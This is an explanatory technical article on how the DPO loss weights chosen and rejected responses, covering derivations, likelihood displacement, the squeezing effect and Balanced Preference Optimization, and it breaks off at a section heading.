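# Gradient weighting in DPO and in thresholded preference objectives

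## The DPO loss and the weight it puts on each response

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person (or, often now, another model) preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of open models began adopting it in late 2023. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons, but that many developers still use DPO and its relatives because they are easy to run. Recent users include the makers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*.

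A DPO update moves the model towards the preferred response and away from the other one, with equal weight on each. Thresholded objectives, a later group of methods, change those weights once a response has moved far enough, and a few of them update only one response of a pair at a time. To judge whether these changes help, we need to know what the equal weight in DPO is and where it comes from.

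### Pairs, log-probabilities and log-ratios

The preferred answer in a pair is the chosen response, y_w (w for "winner"), and the other is the rejected response, y_l. The model being trained is the policy, π_θ, with parameters θ. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO began.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

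log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. These sums are large negative numbers. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a log-probability of about −241 in natural logarithms. Real values look much the same. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. After one pass through the data, the average was −247.2 for chosen responses and −258.9 for rejected ones.

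A raw log-probability depends heavily on how long a response is and how ordinary its wording is, neither of which has much to do with preference. DPO therefore measures each response against the reference model, which gives two log-ratios:

r_w = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

r_l = log π_θ(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)

A log-ratio of 10 means that the policy makes the response about 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does. For a 200-token response, this is an average increase of only about 5% in each token's probability. DPO increases the margin, m = r_w − r_l, which is the difference between the two log-ratios.

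At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero for every pair, even one in which the model strongly favours the rejected response. A negative margin therefore means that the policy has moved towards the rejected response relative to where it began. Whatever the sign of the margin, the policy may find either response more probable. When people call a pair "misranked" under DPO, they mean it in this relative sense.

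### Where the loss comes from

RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the preference labels. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses with high scores. Scores are usually related to labels by the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If two responses have rewards R_w and R_l, an annotator prefers the first with probability σ(R_w − R_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second stage also includes a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's.

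Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about this trade-off. The best possible policy gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(R/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solved for R, the formula expresses a response's reward as β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the Bradley–Terry probability with β r_w and β r_l in place of the rewards, and there is no longer any need for a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

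L = −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)) = −log σ(βm)

Rafailov and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β and call the product the implicit reward, whereas *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin without β. The second convention is more convenient here because β affects the gradient in two separate ways.

### Differentiating the loss

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each policy parameter. A gradient step moves each parameter a small distance against its slope to reduce the loss. Deriving the DPO gradient requires only the chain rule.

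Write z = βm for the number inside the sigmoid. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)). Because 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), this is simply −σ(−z). Next, z is β times the margin, which brings out a factor of β:

dL/dm = −β σ(−βm)

Last comes the gradient of the margin itself. It contains four log-probabilities, but two of them belong to the reference model, which does not change during training, so their gradients are zero. The other two survive:

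∇m = ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)

Multiplying the pieces together gives the gradient of the loss, and stepping against it with a learning rate η gives the update:

∇L = −β σ(−βm) [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

θ ← θ + η β σ(−βm) [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

A response's gradient weight is the number that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability in the update. This weight is +β σ(−βm) for the chosen response and −β σ(−βm) for the rejected response.

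(Anyone who checks this against the paper should use its main text. The appendix with the derivation prints the two log-ratios in swapped order inside the sigmoid and arrives at a weight of β σ(βm). That weight would grow as the margin grew, which is the reverse of what DPO does.)

A network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step converts these scores into probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) differentiates the DPO loss with respect to the logits. At each position of the chosen response, a gradient step raises the logit of the token that occurs there in proportion to β σ(−βm)(1 − p), where p is that token's current probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to β σ(−βm) times that token's probability. In the rejected response, all the signs flip. Because the weight β σ(−βm) is the same at every position of both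 responses, the changes vary from token to token only through the policy's current probabilities, and two equal weights need not move the model by equal amounts.

In the DPO update, the reference model has no gradient of its own and enters only through the margin m inside σ(−βm). It can therefore change the size of the step for a given pair, but not its direction.

### How large the weight is

Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. With that value the formula gives the following weights.

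| Margin | β × margin | Loss | Sigmoid factor σ(−βm) | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | +0.088 | −0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | +0.012 | −0.012 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | +0.0007 | −0.0007 |

Margins of this size are common for whole responses. Raising the probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response by about 10%, without changing the probability of the rejected response, produces a margin of 20. In Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run, the average gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities grew by 42 between the first epoch (one pass through the data) and the hundredth.

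Under the Bradley–Terry model, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it, σ(βm) is the probability that the policy assigns to the annotator's label. The sigmoid factor σ(−βm) is then the probability it assigns to the opposite label. At a margin of 20, the policy assigns 88% probability to the annotator's label, so the weight is 0.12. A misranked pair at a margin of −20 gets more than seven times that weight, and about 130 times the weight of a pair at 50.

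The factor can never exceed 1, so even a badly misranked pair counts at most twice as much as one the policy has not yet learned anything about. But the factor can get arbitrarily close to 0 for pairs the policy already ranks correctly. DPO's weighting therefore mostly reduces the influence of these pairs and only mildly increases that of misranked ones. If margins keep growing, the contributions of most pairs shrink to almost nothing, which is known as saturation.

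Sasaki and Sato measured how uneven the weighting becomes. They summed each pair's sigmoid factor over the course of training and calculated the share of the total that came from the tenth of pairs with the largest sums. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback (a dataset labelled by GPT-4), the share was 12% after the first epoch, close to the 10% that an even spread would give, and 52% after the third. The margins of those pairs stayed low, and some may have done so because the label was wrong. If an annotator chose the wrong answer, a policy that has learned the right preference from other pairs will have a negative margin on this one, and the mistaken label will get a large weight because the formula doesn't distinguish a model's error from an annotator's.

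Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the sigmoid factor. Their "unlikelihood" baseline raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with constant weights. When asked to summarise two Reddit posts, the trained model produced a few sensible words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. Two samples are weak evidence, but the researchers found the method's output so generally meaningless that they left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. They explain, plausibly, that a log-probability can fall without limit, so training with a constant weight never stops lowering that of the rejected response. However, the reference model acts only through the sigmoid factor, so the experiment removes both at once.

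### What β does to the weight

β stands in front of the sigmoid factor and also inside it, so changing it does more than lengthen or shorten the steps. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes the point for a close relative of the DPO loss, one that averages log-probabilities over length and has no reference model: a larger β strengthens the updates on pairs with a negative gap and makes the gradient die away faster on pairs with a positive one. The same holds for DPO. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a pair at −20 has a weight of almost exactly 0.5 and a pair at +20 has a weight of about 0.00002. At β = 0.01 the same two pairs have weights of 0.0055 and 0.0045, which is hardly any distinction at all. A small β makes DPO treat pairs nearly alike over the range of margins where a large β all but ignores the well-ranked ones.

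The choice of β matters a good deal in practice. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO at several values of β and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline. The length-corrected win rate was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. They link the differences to the sigmoid factor, which they call the learning signal, because it falls sooner when β is large. This explanation is plausible, but the win rates alone cannot establish it. β also sets how strongly the objective holds the policy near the reference model, and a model that has barely moved from its starting point would score poorly too.

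### Only the difference counts

Whatever the value of β, the weight discriminates between pairs and never between the two responses inside a pair. This follows from the form of the loss. Taken as a function of the two log-ratios, it has these slopes:

∂L/∂r_w = −β σ(−βm)

∂L/∂r_l = +β σ(−βm)

The derivatives of the loss with respect to r_w and r_l are equal and opposite everywhere. Raising r_w by one unit reduces the loss as much as lowering r_l by one unit, and changing both log-ratios by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

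Suppose the margin is 20 and β is 0.1. The loss is then 0.13, and the next update has weights of +0.012 and −0.012, however the policy reached that margin. The log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses could be 20 and 0, 10 and −10, 0 and −20, or −30 and −50. In the last case, both responses are far less probable than they were at the start. Both also became less probable in Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run, an instance of likelihood displacement in which the chosen responses lost 61 units of log-probability between the first epoch and the thousandth and the rejected ones lost 178.

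The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios because, in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability of a preference. The same property allowed the prompt-dependent term to cancel from the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that fixing the differences in reward between all responses to a prompt also fixes the log-ratios, since the policy's probabilities must sum to one. But a training pair supplies only one of those differences, so the absolute levels of its two log-ratios depend on the network, the other pairs in the data and the optimiser.

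A practitioner may well care about the absolute levels. Someone who trains a model on correct solutions to mathematics problems presumably wants those solutions to become more probable, and would consider it a worse result if they became less probable, even if the wrong solutions' probability fell further. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to DPO on this ground in *BPO*. Their method, Balanced Preference Optimization, scores the two log-ratios separately and updates whichever response lags behind.

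## Which response moves the model more under DPO

A common criticism of DPO is that the rejected response drives training, so the model learns mainly what to avoid. This claim could refer to at least three things: the weights on the two log-probabilities, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability, or how far each response moves the model's parameters and how that affects the other response.

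The claim that one response moves the model more is false if it refers to the weights, because the two responses' weights are equal in size and opposite in sign in every DPO update. Most published arguments for the claim are based on the slopes instead.

### Slopes with respect to probability

Write P_w and P_l for the policy's probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. The derivative of log P is 1/P, so the chain rule gives:

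∂L/∂P_w = −β σ(−βm) / P_w

∂L/∂P_l = +β σ(−βm) / P_l

The DPO loss has one slope with respect to the chosen response's probability, P_w, and another with respect to the rejected response's probability, P_l. The size of the first divided by the size of the second is P_l/P_w. If the chosen response is five times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is five times as steep in the rejected response's probability. This imbalance grows as training raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

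Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) derive this ratio in *3D-Properties* and draw three predictions from it. The rejected response's probability should fall much faster than the chosen one's rises. DPO should then lose its influence on the chosen response and only suppress the rejected one. Eventually both should become less probable, and the probability they lose should spread across responses outside the training data.

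Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, make a similar argument with a different ratio. They divide each response's probability by the reference model's, so their ratio is e^(r_l − r_w), or e^(−m). It equals 1 for every pair at the start of training and is about two billionths at a margin of 20. They argue that it stays below 1 for any pair, because training raises the chosen response's relative probability and lowers the rejected response's. However, the ratio is above 1 for a pair with a negative margin, and the loss is then steeper in the chosen response's relative probability.

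For an untrained pair with P_w = 0.10 and P_l = 0.02, the ratio of the loss's slope in the chosen response to its slope in the rejected one is 0.2 when measured in probabilities and 1 when measured in log-probabilities. This suggests that the imbalance depends on the units. The effect of the units is much larger for whole responses. With the average log-probabilities from Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run, −247.2 for the chosen response and −258.9 for the rejected one, the loss would be about 120,000 times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the chosen response's. Ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.3 each change this ratio by a factor of about 170,000, so it depends heavily on which response is longer.

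Gradient descent changes parameters, and a probability's gradient with respect to the parameters contains the probability itself:

∇P = P ∇log P

The factor P cancels the 1/P in the slope, leaving the log-probability gradient with its usual weight. *InfoPO* (2025) misses this cancellation when it infers that the parameter update towards the rejected response becomes extremely large as P_l approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same argument from the logarithm's concavity, which it says amplifies the rejected response's effect. A fall of 0.01 in a small probability does reduce the loss more than a rise of 0.01 in a larger one, but a gradient step does not move the two probabilities by the same amount.

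### A test with one logit per response

The simplest model for checking this has one free logit for each possible response and a softmax that turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose P_w = 0.10 and P_l = 0.02, with the remaining 0.88 on other responses. The gradient of log P_w with respect to each logit is minus that response's probability, plus 1 for the chosen logit. The gradient of log P_l is the same, except that the 1 is added for the rejected logit. DPO weights the two gradients equally, so the probabilities cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other. One DPO step therefore raises the chosen logit by ηβ σ(−βm), the learning rate times the weight, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

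| Response | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.10 | +1 | +0.92 | +0.092 |
| Rejected | 0.02 | −1 | −1.08 | −0.022 |
| All others | 0.88 | 0 | −0.08 each | −0.070 in total |

The loss is five times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the chosen response's, but the two log-probabilities change by almost the same amount. The chosen response's probability therefore changes four times as much as the rejected one's. Most of the probability it gains comes from responses outside the pair.

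The chosen log-probability changes by 1 − P_w + P_l, which is positive for any probabilities below 1. If P_w were 0.1 and P_l were one in a million, the slopes would differ by a factor of 100,000, and the chosen log-probability would still rise by 0.90. So the P_l/P_w ratio alone cannot explain likelihood displacement.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, nevertheless name this ratio as the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. They derive the imbalance from the logarithms in the loss and report no measured gradient lengths. Their analysis gives each response a single logit and assumes that the logits' parameter gradients are about equal in length and nearly orthogonal. Their only remark about real gradients is that the average cosine between the logits' gradients is negative, and they give no figures for it. Their own first theorem shows that,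 under their assumptions, DPO raises the chosen logit exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one, as in the table above.

They also contrast DPO with the reward model in RLHF, whose loss has equal and opposite slopes for the two responses. But those slopes are with respect to rewards, and DPO's loss also has equal and opposite slopes with respect to its implicit rewards, so the contrast comes from comparing different variables. Their remedy, a reweighted loss called Balanced-DPO, may still help, since changing the weights changes the update.

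Yan and colleagues did see the probability of the chosen responses fall in a simulation. They trained a three-layer network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts, with the chosen and rejected responses starting at a probability of 0.12. Over 500 epochs, the average probability of the chosen responses rose and then fell, while responses outside the training data became more likely. The slope for the rejected responses grew sharply over the same period, and Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to it. But that slope grows just as sharply in the one-logit model, where the probability of the chosen response never stops rising. Unlike the one-logit model, the simulation uses the same network parameters for all responses and prompts, so a step for one response also changes the others.

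### Length and overlap of the two gradients

When responses share parameters, the effect of a training step depends on the lengths of their log-probability gradients and how closely those gradients align. A gradient's length measures how strongly its response moves the parameters. Let A be the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, B the squared length of the rejected response's, and c their inner product (the sum of the products of their components, positive when the gradients point broadly the same way).

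A small step changes a log-probability by the inner product of its gradient with the step. The DPO step is the chosen gradient minus the rejected one, times ηβ σ(−βm). In units of that factor:

change in r_w ≈ A − c

change in r_l ≈ −(B − c)

change in m ≈ A + B − 2c

The last line is the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, so it cannot be negative. A small enough DPO step on a pair therefore never reduces that pair's margin. This guarantee does not apply to either response by itself.

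Suppose A = 1, B = 9 and c = 1.5, so the rejected gradient is three times as long as the chosen one and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The chosen log-ratio changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by −(9 − 1.5) = −7.5. The margin grows by 7, so the loss improves even though the chosen response becomes less probable. This happens because the update combines a term of length 1 along the chosen gradient with a term of length 3 against the rejected gradient, and the second term has a component of 1.5 opposite the chosen gradient. The rejected response therefore contributes more to this update, although both gradients have equal weight.

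If the lengths are swapped, so that A = 9 and B = 1, the chosen log-ratio rises by 7.5 and the rejected one rises by 0.5. When the lengths are equal, the chosen log-ratio can't fall and the rejected one can't rise, because the inner product of two gradients never exceeds the product of their lengths. The chosen log-ratio falls only if c is larger than A, which requires the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one and sufficiently aligned with it. If the chosen gradient has length 1 and the rejected one has length 3, a cosine above one third is enough.

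In the one-logit model, if the other responses each have a tiny probability, A is about 0.81, B about 0.97 and c about −0.11. The argument from slopes is partly right, because the improbable response has a slightly longer gradient, but it is nowhere near five times as long. The overlap is negative, so each push helps the other.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these formulas and called the dependence of each response's change on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. On held-out pairs, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities tended to fall together while the margin grew, though they also show a run in which both rose. They attribute the more common fall to the rejected gradient often being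 longer than the chosen one, but they give no figures for its length.

The logit formulas give two reasons to expect a larger gradient from the rejected response than from the chosen one. First, a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response tends to have a larger gradient. Second, each token contributes less as its probability approaches 1, because the probability has little room left to rise. Developers usually fine-tune a model on good answers before DPO, which makes the chosen response more probable and shrinks its gradient.

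### Shared words

Two responses to the same prompt usually share many words. Yuan and colleagues worked out the effect of this overlap for two responses that differ in a single token, such as "It has a positive sentiment" and "It has a negative sentiment".

Up to the differing word, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients are identical and cancel. At the differing word, the one-logit model applies, and the chosen token's probability rises. (The formula in the main text has the two probabilities the wrong way round; the appendix has 1 − P_w + P_l.) The word "sentiment" then follows in both responses, after slightly different contexts, and DPO pushes its probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Suppose the policy gives it a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative". The upward push on its logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1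 and the downward push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net effect is to make "sentiment" less probable after both. Every further shared word adds to this loss of probability, provided that the policy is more confident of these words in the chosen response, which the theorem assumes.

One test of this used GPT-2 small, with tweets as prompts and the true and false sentiment labels as chosen and rejected responses. The chosen log-probability rose when the response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when "sentiment" was added, and fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities became negative for single-word responses. It was positive when the responses had an ending, and larger for the longer ending. The gradients for the words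 "positive" and "negative" pointed in different directions, while those for some of the words shared by both responses were almost parallel.

The directions are as predicted, but the formula did not fully pass the test. In the runs with endings, the inner product never exceeded the chosen gradient's squared length, so the formula predicts that the chosen response should become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. Another possibility is that other pairs made the chosen response less likely, since in these data the answer "Positive sentiment" is chosen for cheerful tweets and rejected for gloomy ones. A, B and c describe a single pair, so they leave out such effects, and a real batch contains many pairs.

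### Likelihood displacement

Shared words can't fully explain likelihood displacement, because it also occurs with single-token responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this using prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They assigned each prompt a preferred and a dispreferred one-word answer. After briefly fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this ten times with different prompts.

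| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred word | Examples of words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (lower case) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The figures are averages over the ten runs, taken at the point where the fall was largest. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic when those responses mean something else. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it answer "Yes".

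This contradicts the one-logit model and a theorem by Yuan and colleagues that single-token responses move in the right directions. The theorem assumes that only the network's last layer is trained, while Razin and colleagues train the rest of the network too. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way.

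A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how a DPO update can lower the logit of the preferred token. Let the preferred token "No" be (1, 0.5), the dispreferred token "Never" be (2, 0), and "Yes" be (−1, 0.5), where the first number stands for strength of negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0.5). Moving the hidden embedding by that vector changes the logit of "No" by −0.75, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1.25. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, as DPO requires, but "Yes" benefits because "No" differs from "Never" mostly in being less negative.

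For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' hidden embeddings, each summed over all positions, minus the squared norm of the chosen sum. The score has the form c − A, with summed hidden embeddings in place of the gradients, so a high value should mean a large fall in the chosen response's probability.

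To check, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs from five points of the ranking. Subsets with higher scores caused more severe displacement in every model they tried. Training on high-scoring subsets made the chosen responses much less probable, while training on low-scoring ones made them more probable. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one response into the other, did not predict the drop in probability. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-words account. In natural data, the similarity that matters is between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and counting common words measures it poorly. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer of the two, which fits the argument about gradient length.

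The same mechanism can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They generated two answers to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferred. Since the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and a reward model chose between them. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, as did adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the chosen responses, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

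Displacement is therefore easy to produce and sometimes harmful, but observing it does not prove harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is mostly benign in that setting.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when both responses in a pair become less probable, much of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect and attribute it to the part of the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability.

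In the one-logit model, suppose the favourite response has probability 0.70, the chosen response 0.10 and the rejected response 0.02, with the rest spread thinly over other responses. A step against the rejected response alone lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's current probability. The favourite's logit therefore rises most. Because probabilities must sum to one, a response whose logit rises less than average loses probability. The favourite's log-probability rises by 0.22, while the chosen response's falls by 0.38. Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single softmax choice, the probability of the rejected option always falls and that of the most likely remaining option always rises. They describe the other effects only as tendencies. Likely options generally gain at the expense of unlikely ones, especially when the model is already confident and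 when the rejected option was improbable to begin with.

DPO pairs the push against the rejected response with an equally weighted push for the chosen one. For a single choice between free logits, the push for the chosen response adds 1.30 to its log-probability, so the total is again 0.92, and the favourite falls slightly. The squeeze therefore cancels in this case, but it may not in a longer text, because after the first word on which the two responses differ, each push applies to a different context. DPO then lowers the probability of the rejected response's tokens in contexts where no push raises the chosen response's tokens, and the network carries part of the squeeze from one context to the other. Ren and Sutherland note that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences are involved.

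Their experiments used 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrased versions of both answers and unrelated sentences. Under DPO, all of these eventually fell. They also recorded the probability of the token that the model currently ranked first at each position in the chosen responses. The total log-probability of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during ordinary fine-tuning (from −130 to −90). A model that puts so much probability on its top-ranked tokens tends to repeat phrases, which could account for some of the repetitive text that models produce after preference training.

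They also tried an intervention, which is better evidence for the cause than the curves. If the squeeze comes from pushing down improbable responses, making the rejected responses more probable before DPO should weaken it. They fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses and another on only the chosen ones, then ran DPO on each. In the model trained on both, the probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly during DPO, and the most probable tokens gained less probability. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the other, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

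*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same analysis to models that handle images as well as text. It traces the problem to the rejected response's part of the gradient in "easy" pairs, where the rejected response is already improbable. The sigmoid factor is small for such pairs, but according to the paper, it is often not small enough to suppress a rejected part that is large and noisy.

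Displacement can also occur when the rejected response is not improbable. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the model had written both responses itself, so neither was unusual for it, but the chosen refusals still lost probability.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into its chosen and rejected parts and measures which one pushes the model towards the answers it gives at the end of training. On new prompts similar to the training data, the push came mostly from the chosen part. The rejected part had no clear effect on which answers the model ended up giving, though it may still help the model generalise. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the push against rejected responses produces the answers the model eventually favours. However, the two experiments measured different things. Ren and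 Sutherland tracked the top-ranked token after each prefix of a given answer, while the later paper used complete answers generated by the finished model.

### Influence on the update and value as training data

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones, although the discussion above might suggest the opposite. The trained model's performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, but hardly changed when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the chosen ones fixed. Performance also rose when they improved both without changing the gap in quality between them.

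They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

On a logarithmic scale, the distributions of chosen and rejected responses have equal and opposite weight, as the two responses do in the gradient. Their effects differ when one of them is close to zero. A response that never occurs among the chosen ones gets no probability if it occurs among the rejected ones, however rarely, so changing how often different bad answers appear as rejected responses makes little difference to the good ones. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, and the ideal policy imitates the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues also analyse a simplified version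 of DPO in which the model generates new rejected responses during training while the chosen ones stay fixed. They conclude that this amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint, and a network that shares parameters between responses may never reach it. Another theorem from the same paper implies that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it appears in no pair. Real models can depart far from this, as in the example where training on a preference for "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

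The result about data quality is consistent with a long rejected gradient. The gradient measures how far a pair moves the model, while a response's value as data depends on how the finished model would differ if another response replaced it. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) writes the first DPO gradient as β/2 × (average rejected gradient − average chosen gradient). Replacing the rejected responses with others that have about the same average gradient therefore barely changes the first step, even if the rejected part is three times as long as the chosen part. This means a response can cause most of the movement and still be easy to replace. The chosen response may determine which answers the model learns to give even if its gradient is short.

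Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected responses, which is different from leaving them out or making them resemble the chosen ones. Making them resemble the chosen ones changes c, and this had a large effect in the refusal experiment. There, the rejected response was a second refusal, which is also a good answer to an unsafe request, and training on these pairs made Llama comply with requests it had previously refused.

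## How a switching objective picks the response to update

Under DPO, a large fall in the rejected log-ratio can make up for a smaller fall in the chosen one. Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO) prevents this with a switching objective, a loss that updates only whichever response in a pair currently lags behind.

### The loss and its gradient

BPO keeps the DPO loss but puts a different quantity, the balanced margin b, in place of the margin:

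b = min(r_w, −α r_l)

L = −log σ(βb)

The chosen response's score is its log-ratio r_w. The rejected response's score is −α r_l, which grows as that response becomes less probable. The constant α, which Sun and colleagues call the gap adaptor, lies between 0 and 1 and scales down the rejected response's score before the comparison.

The derivative of the loss with respect to b is −β σ(−βb), as in DPO, but the gradient of b differs. A small change in the larger of two numbers leaves their minimum unchanged, so only the response with the lower score contributes to that gradient.

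If r_w is below −α r_l, then b = r_w and

∇L = −β σ(−β r_w) ∇log π_θ(y_w | x)

If r_w is above −α r_l, then b = −α r_l and

∇L = +αβ σ(αβ r_l) ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)

Gradient descent steps against these gradients, so the chosen response has a weight of +β σ(−β r_w) in the first case and the rejected response has a weight of −αβ σ(αβ r_l) in the second. In each case, the other response has a weight of zero. The nonzero weight depends only on the log-ratio of the response that BPO updates, not on the margin.

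For four pairs that each have a margin of 20, DPO with β = 0.1 treats them all alike, but BPO with α = 1 does not.

| r_w | r_l | Balanced margin | BPO loss | BPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Rejected, −0.05 |
| 10 | −10 | 10 | 0.31 | Tie |
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0.69 | Chosen, +0.05 |
| −30 | −50 | −30 | 3.05 | Chosen, +0.095 |

BPO gives the largest loss and the largest weight to the last pair, in which both responses have lost probability. If r_l fell from −50 to −100, the DPO loss would drop from 0.13 to 0.0009, but the BPO loss would stay at 3.05.

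A response's probability can change even when its weight is zero, because the two responses share parameters. In the earlier example, the chosen gradient has a squared length of 1, the rejected gradient has a squared length of 9, and their inner product is 1.5. Updating only the chosen response raises r_w by 1 and r_l by 1.5, in units of the learning rate times the weight. This shrinks the margin, which a small enough DPO step on a single pair can never do. Updating only the rejected response lowers r_l by 9 and r_w by 1.5.

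### The switching line

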